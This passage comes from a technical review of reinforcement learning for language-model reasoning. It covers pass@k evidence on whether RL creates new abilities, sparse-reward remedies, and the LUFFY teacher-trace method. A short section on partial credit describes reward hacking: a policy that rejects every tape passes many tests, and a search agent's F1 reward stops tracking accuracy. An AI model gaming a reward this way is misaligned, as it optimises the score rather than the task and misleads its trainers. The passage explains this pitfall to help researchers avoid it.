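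Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigns the RL model's solutions about the same likelihood as its own more typical solutions. They tested this on only two AIME problems, which is weak support for a claim about all reasoning paths.

### How much of the gain is new

Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, measured the two effects separately. Let $U$ be the set of test problems the model got wrong before RL and $S$ the set it got right, judged by one attempt in which it always chose the most probable token. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the trained model answers problem $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The change in the number of correct answers is then

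$$\underbrace{\sum_{i \in U} c_i}_{\text{progress}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \in S} (1 - c_j)}_{\text{regression}}$$

Now let $s_i$ be 1 if at least one of $k$ attempts sampled *before* RL was correct. Progress splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{i \in U} c_i \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{i \in U} c_i\, s_i}_{\text{self-distillation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i \in U} c_i\,(1 - s_i)}_{\text{capability gain}}$$

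Self-distillation counts problems the model could already solve occasionally and now solves on the first try, while capability gain counts those it had failed in all $k$ attempts. Nath and colleagues set $k$ to 16, the number of rollouts per problem in training.

Nath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters for 256 steps on mathematics, science and programming. Self-distillation accounted for most of the progress at every size. The share from capability gain was never zero, and it was largest for the smallest model. Each model learned to solve about a quarter of the problems it had previously got wrong, which was about 800 of 3,195 for the smallest model and 380 of 1,532 for the largest. They used this result to motivate Guide-GRPO, which gives the model hints after it fails.

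Sixteen failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all 16 attempts, so some of the capability gain is probably self-distillation of rare successes. Nath and colleagues acknowledge this by defining an "absolute" capability gain, which raises the number of attempts, $k$, until further attempts add almost nothing, but their main results use $k = 16$. Those results are still informative about sparse rewards, because a GRPO group of 16 would usually have given no signal on these problems at the start of training, yet the trained model solved some of them. These were test problems, so the model must have learned to solve them by training on other problems.

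A base model can sometimes solve problems that seem to require RL if it gets more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2026 interpretability study, identified 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got right only after RL. The model before RL solved all of them within 64 attempts. The study also found that longer training improved reasoning modestly and formatting much more.

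Token limits complicate all these measurements, because an unfinished attempt counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the models they started from, all of which already wrote long reasoning traces. Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- *Finishing* is answering before the token limit.
- *Reliability* is being right more often among finished answers.
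- *Reach* is the RL model's score on problems the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the starting model's score on problems where the reverse is true.

Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which the starting models often hit before completing an answer, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang selected problems on which RL had helped at the 4,000-token limit. At that limit, the starting model scored 44% on them and the RL model scored 68%, but with 64,000 tokens the starting model scored 80%.

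Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and just 3.5% of them, about five, held up after resampling or reading. However, a problem cannot count towards the RL model's reach if the starting model leaves any of its eight attempts unfinished. Hard problems tend to need long answers, so this strict rule may exclude some of the problems most likely to show new ability.

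### Longer and broader training

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the earlier experiments were too narrow and stopped too soon. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes this argument to ProRL, an NVIDIA project on prolonged RL training. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how the team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, for about 16,000 more GPU-hours. The team used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

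To keep entropy from collapsing over such a long run, the NVIDIA team raised the upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 40%, so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster. They also kept a small penalty for moving the policy away from a reference model. Because that penalty eventually holds back useful changes too, they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

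These are large gains, but pass@1 alone cannot show whether the model solves new problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested that directly. Four of them had also worked on the ProRL paper, so this is hardly a hostile test. They gave each model between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per problem in most comparisons, and 256 for OLMo-2. They then counted the problems that only the RL model solved (gained) and those that only its starting model solved (lost):

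| RL model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| Open Vision Reasoner 7B | 781 | 3 | 4 |

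Losses exceed gains in every row. Some turnover is inevitable, because a model that rarely solves a problem may miss it in one batch of attempts and solve it in the next. This chance variation alone would produce about as many gains as losses. The last three rows are compatible with that, but 48 gains against 175 losses is far too uneven to be due to chance.

The losses are harder to interpret. In version 1 of ProRL, 26 of the 163 losses came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where one correct answer in 2,048 may well be a guess. Another 48 came from Minerva and OlympiadBench, where the RL model gained only three.

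Some of ProRL's 54.8% improvement on puzzles may come from having learned the answer format. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model often wrote its answers in a form the checker rejected, whereas ProRL had been trained on these puzzles and their format. They relaxed the answer extraction before comparing the two models.

Longer training does not always widen coverage either. Wu and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model with the DAPO recipe for 300 steps. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, some intermediate checkpoints solved more problems within 256 attempts than the starting model did, but the final checkpoint solved fewer. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. The choice of training problems may matter more than the number of steps. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize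 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) both argue that changing the training problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

### What "never solved" can mean

Since a language model gives every text some probability, "never solved" always means unsolved within some number of attempts, and the verdict can change with that number. Wu and colleagues' puzzle results show how much. Each cell gives the starting model's score first and ProRL's second:

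| Puzzle | 1 attempt, % | 128 attempts, % | Most attempts tested, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0 / 18 | 32 / 100 | 100 / 100 (8,192) |
| Coloring a 20-vertex graph | 0 / 88 | 25 / 100 | 90 / 100 (4,096) |
| Boxnet, a planning task | 2 / 10 | 19 / 29 | 35 / 49 (16,384) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4 / 28 | 30 / 30 | 40 / 30 (1,024) |

RL appears to have taught the model to solve most of the dice problems when the comparison stops at 128 attempts, but none of them when it continues to 8,192. On graph coloring, Wu and colleagues count ProRL's lead as an expansion, but the starting model was still catching up when they stopped. The leg-counting result reverses after 128 attempts. Boxnet is the only task where ProRL's lead stays wide as attempts increase.

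Statistics set a limit on what a run of failures can prove. If a model fails $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is 17% for Nath and colleagues' 16 attempts and 0.037%, or about one in 2,700, for 8,192 attempts. Even the largest of these tests cannot distinguish a problem the model solves once in ten thousand attempts from one it would not solve in a billion.

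The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability. Raising the success rate on a graph-coloring puzzle from nearly zero to 88% gives a new ability to someone who can make only a few attempts, but it just saves compute for someone who has a reliable checker and can make thousands. The disagreement is about more than definitions when success rates are far below one in a million, because training would rarely find a success to amplify, as in the worst case that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyze. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a similar view as the current consensus: RL mainly sharpens selection where the base model already succeeds, but may unlock new behavior near the edge of its competence.

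AI systems proved long-open theorems in 2026, but it is unclear how much RL, the base model and search each contributed.

The loss of these problems is real, but rewarding correct answers does not make it inevitable. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k could never fall, at any $k$, under an idealized update that multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor. Real training must therefore differ from this ideal. Two likely causes of the loss are small groups, which reinforce only the correct answers that happen to be sampled, and shared parameters, through which an update for one problem can damage performance on another.

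### More than sharpening

Even if RL makes few new problems solvable, it does more than make the base model's most likely answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues did that kind of sharpening without any training, by raising the base model's probability distribution over whole answers to the fourth power and sampling from the result. This recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from RL on MATH-500, depending on the model, but gave no consistent improvement on AIME. Sharpening raises the probability of answers that were already likely, and on hard problems these are often not the correct answers that a verifiable reward reinforces.

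They then let the base model write the answers, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the pass@1 gain on AIME. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Most of the benefit came from later choices. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" lowered accuracy.

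The mixed procedure also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. It led the base model by a similar amount, but the margin of error for that lead includes zero. RL had evidently taught the model useful choices, but the model's narrower range of answers kept it from fully using them. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that this shows reasoning beyond the base model's reach, because the procedure combines two models and 256 attempts cannot cover everything either model could write.

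### Learning from a teacher

Yue and colleagues found a different result for *distillation*, which here means supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning traces. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's across the whole range of k, but the curve for an RL-trained version did not. They conclude that the teacher model can supply reasoning patterns that RL does not produce.

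That comparison used models with different training data. Wu and colleagues removed this difference by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once with SFT and once with DAPO. Within 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six mathematics tests. The DAPO model solved fewer than the base model on four tests and more on the two AIME sets. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than SFT with one attempt, at 40.8% against 36.0%, but within 256 attempts SFT solved 66.9% of the problems, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%.

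Outside solutions do not always widen coverage, though. When Nath and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on human-written reference solutions, its average pass@16 over seven mathematics tests fell from 58.1% to 53.8%. Ordinary GRPO raised the base model's score to 67.1%. The benefit therefore depends on the kind of solution as well as on whether it comes from outside.

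## Remedies that use no outside solutions

Reference solutions take effort to collect and do not always widen coverage, so researchers have also tried to get a learning signal on hard problems using only the model and the checker. These methods must either raise the success rate $p$ until some rollouts succeed, or change the reward so that failed rollouts no longer all score the same.

Qu and colleagues tested several of these remedies before proposing POPE, which starts rollouts from part of a human-written solution. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems that the model had failed 128 times each.

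### Entropy bonuses and looser clipping

An entropy bonus adds a term to the objective that rewards the policy for spreading its next-token probabilities more evenly. In a zero-reward group, the advantages vanish but the bonus remains, so it pushes the policy towards randomness without favoring useful choices. It also acts on every token, not just on the few decisions that matter. If the chance of writing an acceptable token falls from 99.9% to 99% at each position of a 1,000-token solution, the chance that every token is acceptable falls from 37% to about 1 in 23,000.

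Qu and colleagues combined an entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Entropy rose sharply early in training and never came back down. The share of hard problems with at least one success in eight rollouts stayed close to its level under ordinary RL.

They also tried *clip-higher*, the looser upper clipping limit that NVIDIA's long runs used to preserve entropy. *DAPO* introduced it, raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. It kept the lower limit at 0.2 because a looser one would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero. *DAPO* found that the tokens hitting the upper limit were mostly unlikely ones, with an average probability below 0.2. Adding clip-higher to its recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38.

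The upper limit affects only tokens with a positive advantage, so clip-higher has no effect on a problem until a rollout succeeds. On the hard problems, it also raised entropy without making more of them solvable. Qu and colleagues attribute the rise to the updates that follow rare successes. A correct solution to a hard problem contains many unlikely tokens, and one gradient step cannot make the whole solution likely. Instead, the step disproportionately raises the probability of some of its tokens, often words such as "Wait" and "maybe" that almost any continuation can follow, and lowers the probability of tokens the policy had been confident about. Over many steps, this flattens the policy's token distribution without teaching it the solution.

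This is compatible with DAPO's result. Qu and colleagues report that their runs were very sensitive to the upper limit, and most of their experiments set it at 5.0, far above DAPO's 0.28. In addition, DAPO discards groups without a success, so its gain comes from problems the model can already solve sometimes.

### Optimizing pass@k

Ordinary RL maximizes the success rate of a single attempt. A pass@k objective rewards a set of $k$ attempts for containing at least one success, which should encourage variety. Its gradient for one problem is

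$$\nabla_\theta \left(1-(1-p)^k\right) = k(1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, p$$

With $k = 8$, the factor in front of $\nabla_\theta\, p$ is 7.5 at $p = 0.01$ and only 0.06 at $p = 0.5$. The objective therefore shifts weight from problems the model solves half the time to problems it rarely solves. But $\nabla_\theta\, p$ is proportional to $p$, so when $p$ is practically zero, the gradient is too.

Qu and colleagues used the version from *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025). For $n$ rollouts of which $c$ are correct, it replaces the reward of rollout $i$ with

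$$r_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is correct} \\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{n}\left(1 - \dbinom{n-1-c}{k-1} \Big/ \dbinom{n-1}{k-1}\right) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $k-1$ other rollouts drawn from the group include a success, so a failed attempt can get credit for another rollout's success. If every rollout fails, every $r_i$ is 0. With one success among eight, each failure gets $(k-1)/7$ of the success's reward, which is zero at $k = 1$ and 43% at $k = 4$. At $k = 8$ all eight rollouts get the same reward, so subtracting the group mean leaves no signal.

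In the experiments, raising $k$ lowered both the average reward and the share of hard problems solved within eight attempts. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking gap between correct and incorrect rollouts, and the arithmetic supports their explanation. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* reports the opposite result, with higher $k$ solving more and harder problems, including on task sets where ordinary training had stalled. Both results can be true if the model rarely solved those tasks but did so often enough for sampling to find some successes. A pass@k objective corrects stalling that occurs because easier problems dominate the updates, but it cannot help when there are no successes to learn from.

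### Ray interference

A different hope is that skills learned on easier problems will carry over to hard ones. Qu and colleagues added problems that the starting model solved about 30% of the time:

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1, % | Hard problems, pass@16, % | AIME 2025, pass@1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 |
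| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 |

The easy problems improved AIME scores but worsened performance on the hard set. Ordinary RL on the hard problems alone (second row) made considerable progress. The starting model's nonzero scores help explain this, since they show that it could occasionally solve some of the problems it had failed 128 times.

Qu and colleagues attribute the harm from easy problems to *ray interference*, an effect named by Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) in *Ray Interference*. It occurs only when an update for one task makes another worse and the amount the model learns about a task depends on how well it already performs it. On-policy RL meets the second condition because a policy that rarely succeeds at a task generates little useful data for it.

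Schaul and colleagues work out the smallest example exactly. A policy faces two situations, each with two possible actions, and the correct action differs between them. One of the policy's parameters is a general preference for one action over the other, so improving in one situation hurts the other. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the two success rates, and write $g_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $g_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. Policy-gradient training then changes $J_2$ at the rate

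$$\dot J_2 = 2g_2^2 - g_1 g_2$$

The first term is what the policy learns from its own successes in the second situation, and the second term is the interference from learning the first situation. At $J_1 = 0.5$ and $J_2 = 0.01$, $J_1$ rises at a rate of 0.12 and $J_2$ falls at 0.002. Once the policy has mastered the first situation, the interference stops, but at a success rate of 0.01, $J_2$ then grows at only 0.0002, so overall performance plateaus. Supervised training on the correct actions has the same interference but no plateau, because it does not depend on the policy finding those actions. From the same starting point, it raises $J_2$ at a rate of 0.015.

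Qu and colleagues looked for the effect in a language model by training it on one hard problem, either alone or with one easy problem. On the hard problem alone, the model got no reward until it succeeded by chance, and then it learned quickly. The added easy problem was either the most or the least similar to the hard one, based on a numerical comparison of their texts. The model's initial success rate was about the same on both easy problems. With the least similar one, the model soon mastered the easy problem but took much longer to learn the hard one. The results for the most similar one are reported inconsistently. According to the main text, the model learned slightly faster than on the hard problem alone, but according to a figure caption, it took many more steps.

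The experiment shows the predicted pattern, but a single hard problem is weak evidence because the result depends so much on when one lucky success occurs. Dilution may explain part of the result with larger sets. If training draws evenly from the pool, a hard problem among 1,256 comes up about a fifth as often as one among 256. The last two rows of the table fit this, since the extra easy problems cut pass@1 sharply but left pass@16 about the same, as slower learning would. But performance on the hard set leveled off when Qu and colleagues added easy problems and kept rising when they did not, which dilution alone would not explain.

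### When easier problems help

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh found that easier problems were the only remedy that worked. Their task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, from the center to a given endpoint. With ten branches of ten nodes each, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never succeeded, and ordinary RL left it at zero. So did three methods meant to provide a richer signal or more varied attempts:

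- *VinePPO* scores each step by the change in success rate among fresh completions sampled before and after it. When every completion fails, every step scores zero.
- *Progress rewards* use a different model, the prover, to write those completions. Provers that could solve the task gave nonzero scores to at least half the steps, but the model being trained often degenerated into repeating characters.
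- *Best-of-N fine-tuning*, a relative of the pass@k objective, gives failures very large negative weights when the failure rate is near one. It either produced similar gibberish or, with a stronger penalty for drifting, learned nothing.

Replacing half the training graphs with ones of five branches and five nodes per branch let ordinary RL learn the ten-branch task. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones. Graphs with two branches did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and then guess. Graphs with branches two nodes long, which the model could solve by looking up a single connection, did not help either. Mixing all the sizes worked, so in this case nobody had to know the right difficulty in advance.

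Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found that the kind of task a model trains on matters as well as its difficulty. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, in which a program sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The target puzzles, a family called HAS, require programs that accept any tape containing a given color sequence. After some basic puzzles, training on another pattern-matching family led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but training on an equally difficult family that treats the colors as binary digits did not.

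These results are compatible with Qu and colleagues' experiments. When $p$ is near zero, a hard problem contributes almost nothing to the update, so its success rate depends mostly on the updates for other problems. In the graph task, the same procedure solves small and large cases, so training on small cases raises the success rate on large ones. Two competition problems may share little beyond algebra, so training on one may not help with the other. A theoretical analysis by Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) also finds that RLVR can progress from easier to harder problems when difficulty increases smoothly, whereas large gaps cause learning to stall and then improve suddenly. Qu and colleagues' experiments had a large gap, between problems the model solved 30% of the time and ones it almost never solved. They are therefore stronger evidence against adding arbitrary easy problems than against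 a carefully graded curriculum. For competition mathematics, though, there is no obvious way to construct the intermediate problems.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports success on mathematics with a graded curriculum. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues sample 256 answers per problem to measure its difficulty, then run GRPO on a range of difficulties that includes both solvable and unsolved problems. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while it fell by 0.5 with ordinary RLVR. Before training, the models failed to solve 538 test problems within 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. Training made 226 of these solvable, but the total unsolved fell only to 350, so the models also lost 38 that they had previously solved.

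However, this method does use outside solutions. Before each round of RL, Cai and colleagues fine-tune the model on a teacher's reasoning traces for 20 problems near the edge of its ability. The comparison with ordinary RLVR therefore cannot separate the effect of the curriculum from that of the traces. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gets 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt, well below the 43.6% of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A token limit or answer format may have lowered its score, in which case some problems count as newly solved because the model's answers now finish or parse correctly.

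### Partial credit

Partial credit gives failed rollouts different scores. Suppose eight programs all fail a task with ten tests, but one passes three tests and the others pass none. Under the usual pass-or-fail reward, all eight score 0 and GRPO gets no learning signal from the group. If the reward is instead the fraction of tests passed, the best program scores 0.3 and GRPO reinforces it.

Sun and colleagues used this to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the same model as in the POPE experiments, on HAS. Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed raised that fraction for about 100 steps, but then it leveled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

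Switching back to the pass-or-fail reward at that point worked. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed, and then the rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this *grokking*, meaning sudden success after a long period of apparent stagnation. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a correct program about every 13 steps. The warm-up only had to make successes frequent enough for ordinary RL to find and amplify them.

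This is some of the clearest evidence that RL can take a model well past what it could do in about a hundred attempts, without outside solutions. On a harder family of puzzles, however, the partial score rose a little and leveled off, and no program ever passed all the tests. Sun and colleagues also tried saving the model's own successes and adding as many as three of them to later groups for the same puzzle. The breakthrough came sooner, but the model then improved more slowly, probably because the saved programs were off-policy.

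*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) similarly recommends replacing the pass-or-fail reward with a continuous one when the scores within most groups are identical. Examples include the share of tests passed for code and, for locating an object in an image, the overlap between the predicted and correct regions. This works only for tasks where partial progress can be measured. Mathematics problems with a single final answer usually don't allow this, since an answer of 203 is not nearly right when the correct answer is 204. Scoring the intermediate steps would help only if a checker could judge them reliably.

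Even where a measure of progress exists, the model may learn to raise it without getting closer to a solution. In the Manufactoria puzzles, for example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct. GRPO makes such flaws worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a meaningless difference between failures can produce a full-sized update. In the example with ten tests, the program that passes three gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a complete solution would have received in its place.

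When Verma trained a search agent to answer questions, the reward stopped tracking accuracy. The reward was F1, which measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one. F1 held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Rewards for intermediate steps can also backfire in other areas of RL. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) found that making rewards more frequent can lower the success rate.

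One safeguard is to use partial credit only as a warm-up, as Sun and colleagues did, so that the final reward still requires a complete solution. Verma recommends giving secondary rewards, such as those for correct formatting, only when the answer is also correct. This prevents the model from earning them with wrong answers, but they no longer help on problems the model never solves, because eight wrong answers all score zero again.

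## Adding a teacher's solutions to the group of attempts: LUFFY

Robotics researchers met the sparse-reward problem before language-model researchers did. A robot arm that moves at random almost never completes a task, so one remedy was to add demonstrations. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot hand on 25 demonstrations per task, first by imitation and then by policy gradient with an extra term that kept the policy close to the demonstrations. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, used 100 human demonstrations to teach a simulated arm to stack blocks. Their policy copied a demonstrated action only where a learned estimate of future reward was higher for that action than for the policy's own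 choice, so that it was not tied to the demonstrations, which were often imperfect.

In LUFFY, Yan and colleagues bring demonstrations into GRPO more simply, by treating the teacher's solution as one more attempt at the problem.

### One trace among eight attempts

For each problem, LUFFY samples seven rollouts from the policy and adds one reasoning trace that DeepSeek-R1 wrote beforehand. The trace has already passed the checker, so its reward is always 1. LUFFY then computes advantages over all eight texts, as if the policy had written them all. Because Yan and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, a trace that joins $c$ successful rollouts gets the advantage

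$$1 - \frac{c+1}{8} = \frac{7-c}{8}$$

If all seven rollouts fail, the mean reward is 0.125. The trace gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, whereas ordinary GRPO would have provided no training signal on this problem. If six rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.875. The trace and each successful rollout then get +0.125, and the one failure gets −0.875. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the trace has no effect.

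The teacher's influence therefore fades as the policy improves on each problem, without any schedule. It fades more slowly than you would expect from the advantages alone, because every token counts equally in the objective and the teacher's traces are long. If six rollouts of 1,000 tokens each succeed, a 6,000-token teacher trace supplies half of the tokens that the update reinforces.

### Why plain mixing narrows the policy

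The trace comes from the teacher, so its tokens need a different importance ratio from the rollouts' tokens. In principle, the ratio is $\pi_\theta/\pi_\phi$, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the teacher. In practice, Yan and colleagues set $\pi_\phi$ to 1, so the ratio is $\pi_\theta$.

The simplest version of the method maximizes $\pi$ times the advantage for every token in the trace. The gradient with respect to the token's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the advantage. SFT maximizes $\log \pi$ instead, so its gradient is $1-\pi$.

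This difference matters most for unfamiliar tokens. SFT updates these tokens most strongly, while plain mixing gives the strongest updates to tokens with a probability near 0.5 and very weak ones to tokens near zero. Under plain mixing, tokens with a moderate probability therefore soon become nearly certain, while the probability of unfamiliar tokens, which might carry reasoning the policy lacks, hardly changes. Yan and colleagues found that entropy collapsed much faster under plain mixing than under on-policy RL. Accuracy under plain mixing rose quickly, then leveled off, and its final average on the six mathematics tests was 44.4%, slightly below the 45.5% for on-policy RL.

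Their remedy, *policy shaping*, replaces $\pi$ with

$$f(\pi) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + 0.1}$$

which multiplies the gradient by $f'(\pi) = 0.1/(\pi+0.1)^2$. The table gives the resulting weights on a token's logit, before multiplying by the advantage:

| Token's probability | Plain mixing | With shaping | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.99 |
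| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.10 |

Shaping increases the gradient on tokens with a probability below about 0.22 and reduces it on the rest. The policy therefore learns more from unfamiliar steps and becomes certain of familiar ones more slowly. Shaping raised the mathematics average from 44.4% to 47.8%. When Yan and colleagues added the same function to on-policy RL, the average fell from 45.5% to 42.0%, so it seems to help only with outside text.

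Yan and colleagues chose the constant 0.1 by testing five values between 0.05 and 0.5 and keeping the one that gave the best accuracy. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which introduced PrefixRL, also used 0.1 for its own LUFFY runs after testing three values.

Even with shaping, the rarest tokens get little weight. When $\pi$ is far below 0.1, the weight is about $10\pi$, which is ten times the weight under plain mixing but still proportional to the token's probability. A token with probability one in 10,000 gets about a thousandth of the weight it would get under SFT.

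### A teacher probability of 1

An importance ratio usually reweights text from one source so that it can stand in for text from another. If the teacher writes a token 50% of the time and the policy writes it 1% of the time, the token is overrepresented in the teacher's text by a factor of 50, and the correct ratio, 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, compensates for this. LUFFY uses 0.01 because it treats the teacher's probability as 1 for every token, even where several continuations were reasonable.

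Setting $\pi_\phi = 1$ avoids the need to match token probabilities between DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models, which divide text into tokens differently. It also lets researchers use a public collection of traces without running the teacher again. But the weight no longer converts an average over the teacher's text into an average over the policy's.

Using the teacher's real probabilities would not fully fix this. A complete correction for a token also requires the ratios of all the tokens before it, because the policy would rarely have reached that point in the trace. Yan and colleagues also discarded traces that were wrong or too long, so the remaining traces no longer follow the teacher's original distribution.

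LUFFY's treatment of the trace is better understood as a form of imitation. SFT maximizes the sum of $\log \pi$ over the tokens of a solution, while LUFFY maximizes the sum of $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$, scaled by how often the policy fails the problem. This may be a good objective, but it has to be justified by experiments, because importance-sampling theory does not support it.

Yan and colleagues also leave out clipping for the trace. This has no effect, because clipping limits a positive-advantage token only when its ratio exceeds 1.2, and the trace's ratio is a probability, which cannot exceed 1. They also remove the clip from the policy's own rollouts, which matters more. They argue that the clip slows the large changes needed to learn from a teacher's trace. Removing it raised the mathematics average from 47.8% to 50.1%, a gain equal to half of LUFFY's final lead over on-policy RL.

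The change makes training less stable. *MOER* (2026), which proposes a related method, found that LUFFY became unstable late in training with its default of two updates per batch of rollouts. With four updates, performance collapsed partway through and entropy exploded. *MOER* attributes this to unclipped ratios, which grew very large for tokens whose probabilities had drifted far from their values at sampling time. Its own method, which keeps the clip on the policy's rollouts, remained stable in both settings.

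### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Yan and colleagues describe LUFFY's mixed objective as having a guaranteed rate of convergence. Their theorem assumes that the objective $J$ is smooth, with constant $L$, that no individual gradient is larger than $\sigma$, and that every importance weight lies between two positive limits, $\underline{w}$ and $\overline{w}$. With a suitable learning rate, $K$ training steps then satisfy

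$$\min_{0 \le k < K}\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{\frac{2L\,(J^* - J_0)}{K} \cdot \frac{\overline{w}}{\underline{w}}}$$

where $J_0$ is the starting value of the objective and $J^*$ is its best possible value. The right-hand side shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so with enough steps the gradient must become small at some point. The policy is then close to a *stationary point*, where small changes to the parameters make almost no difference to the objective.

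A stationary point can still be a bad policy. Under ordinary RL, the gradient for a problem is proportional to the model's success rate, so a policy that fails every problem is already close to stationary. The theorem does not show that LUFFY escapes such a policy, solves more problems than on-policy RL, or prevents entropy collapse.

The assumptions also fit the method poorly. With the teacher's probability set to 1 and no clipping, the weight on a trace token is the policy's own probability, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the smallest weight is one in a million and the largest is 1, the last factor makes the bound a thousand times larger. The proof also assumes that the weighted gradients point, on average, in the same direction as the true gradient, which may not be true when the weights differ between samples. The theorem covers only plain mixing, which scored below on-policy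 RL, and not the shaped objective.

### Results against on-policy RL

The fairest published comparison is with Yan and colleagues' own on-policy run, which used the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same problems and eight attempts per problem:

| Test | On-policy RL, % | LUFFY, % |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.1 | 29.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 15.3 | 23.1 |
| AMC | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| MATH-500 | 84.4 | 87.6 |
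| Minerva | 39.3 | 37.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.8 | 57.2 |
| **Mathematics average** | **45.5** | **50.1** |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.3 | 53.0 |
| **Non-mathematical average** | **57.3** | **57.8** |

On the six mathematics tests, LUFFY leads by 4.6 points on average. It is ahead on five of them, and its lead is largest on OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. Outside mathematics, its average lead is only half a point, and it is behind on two of the three tests.

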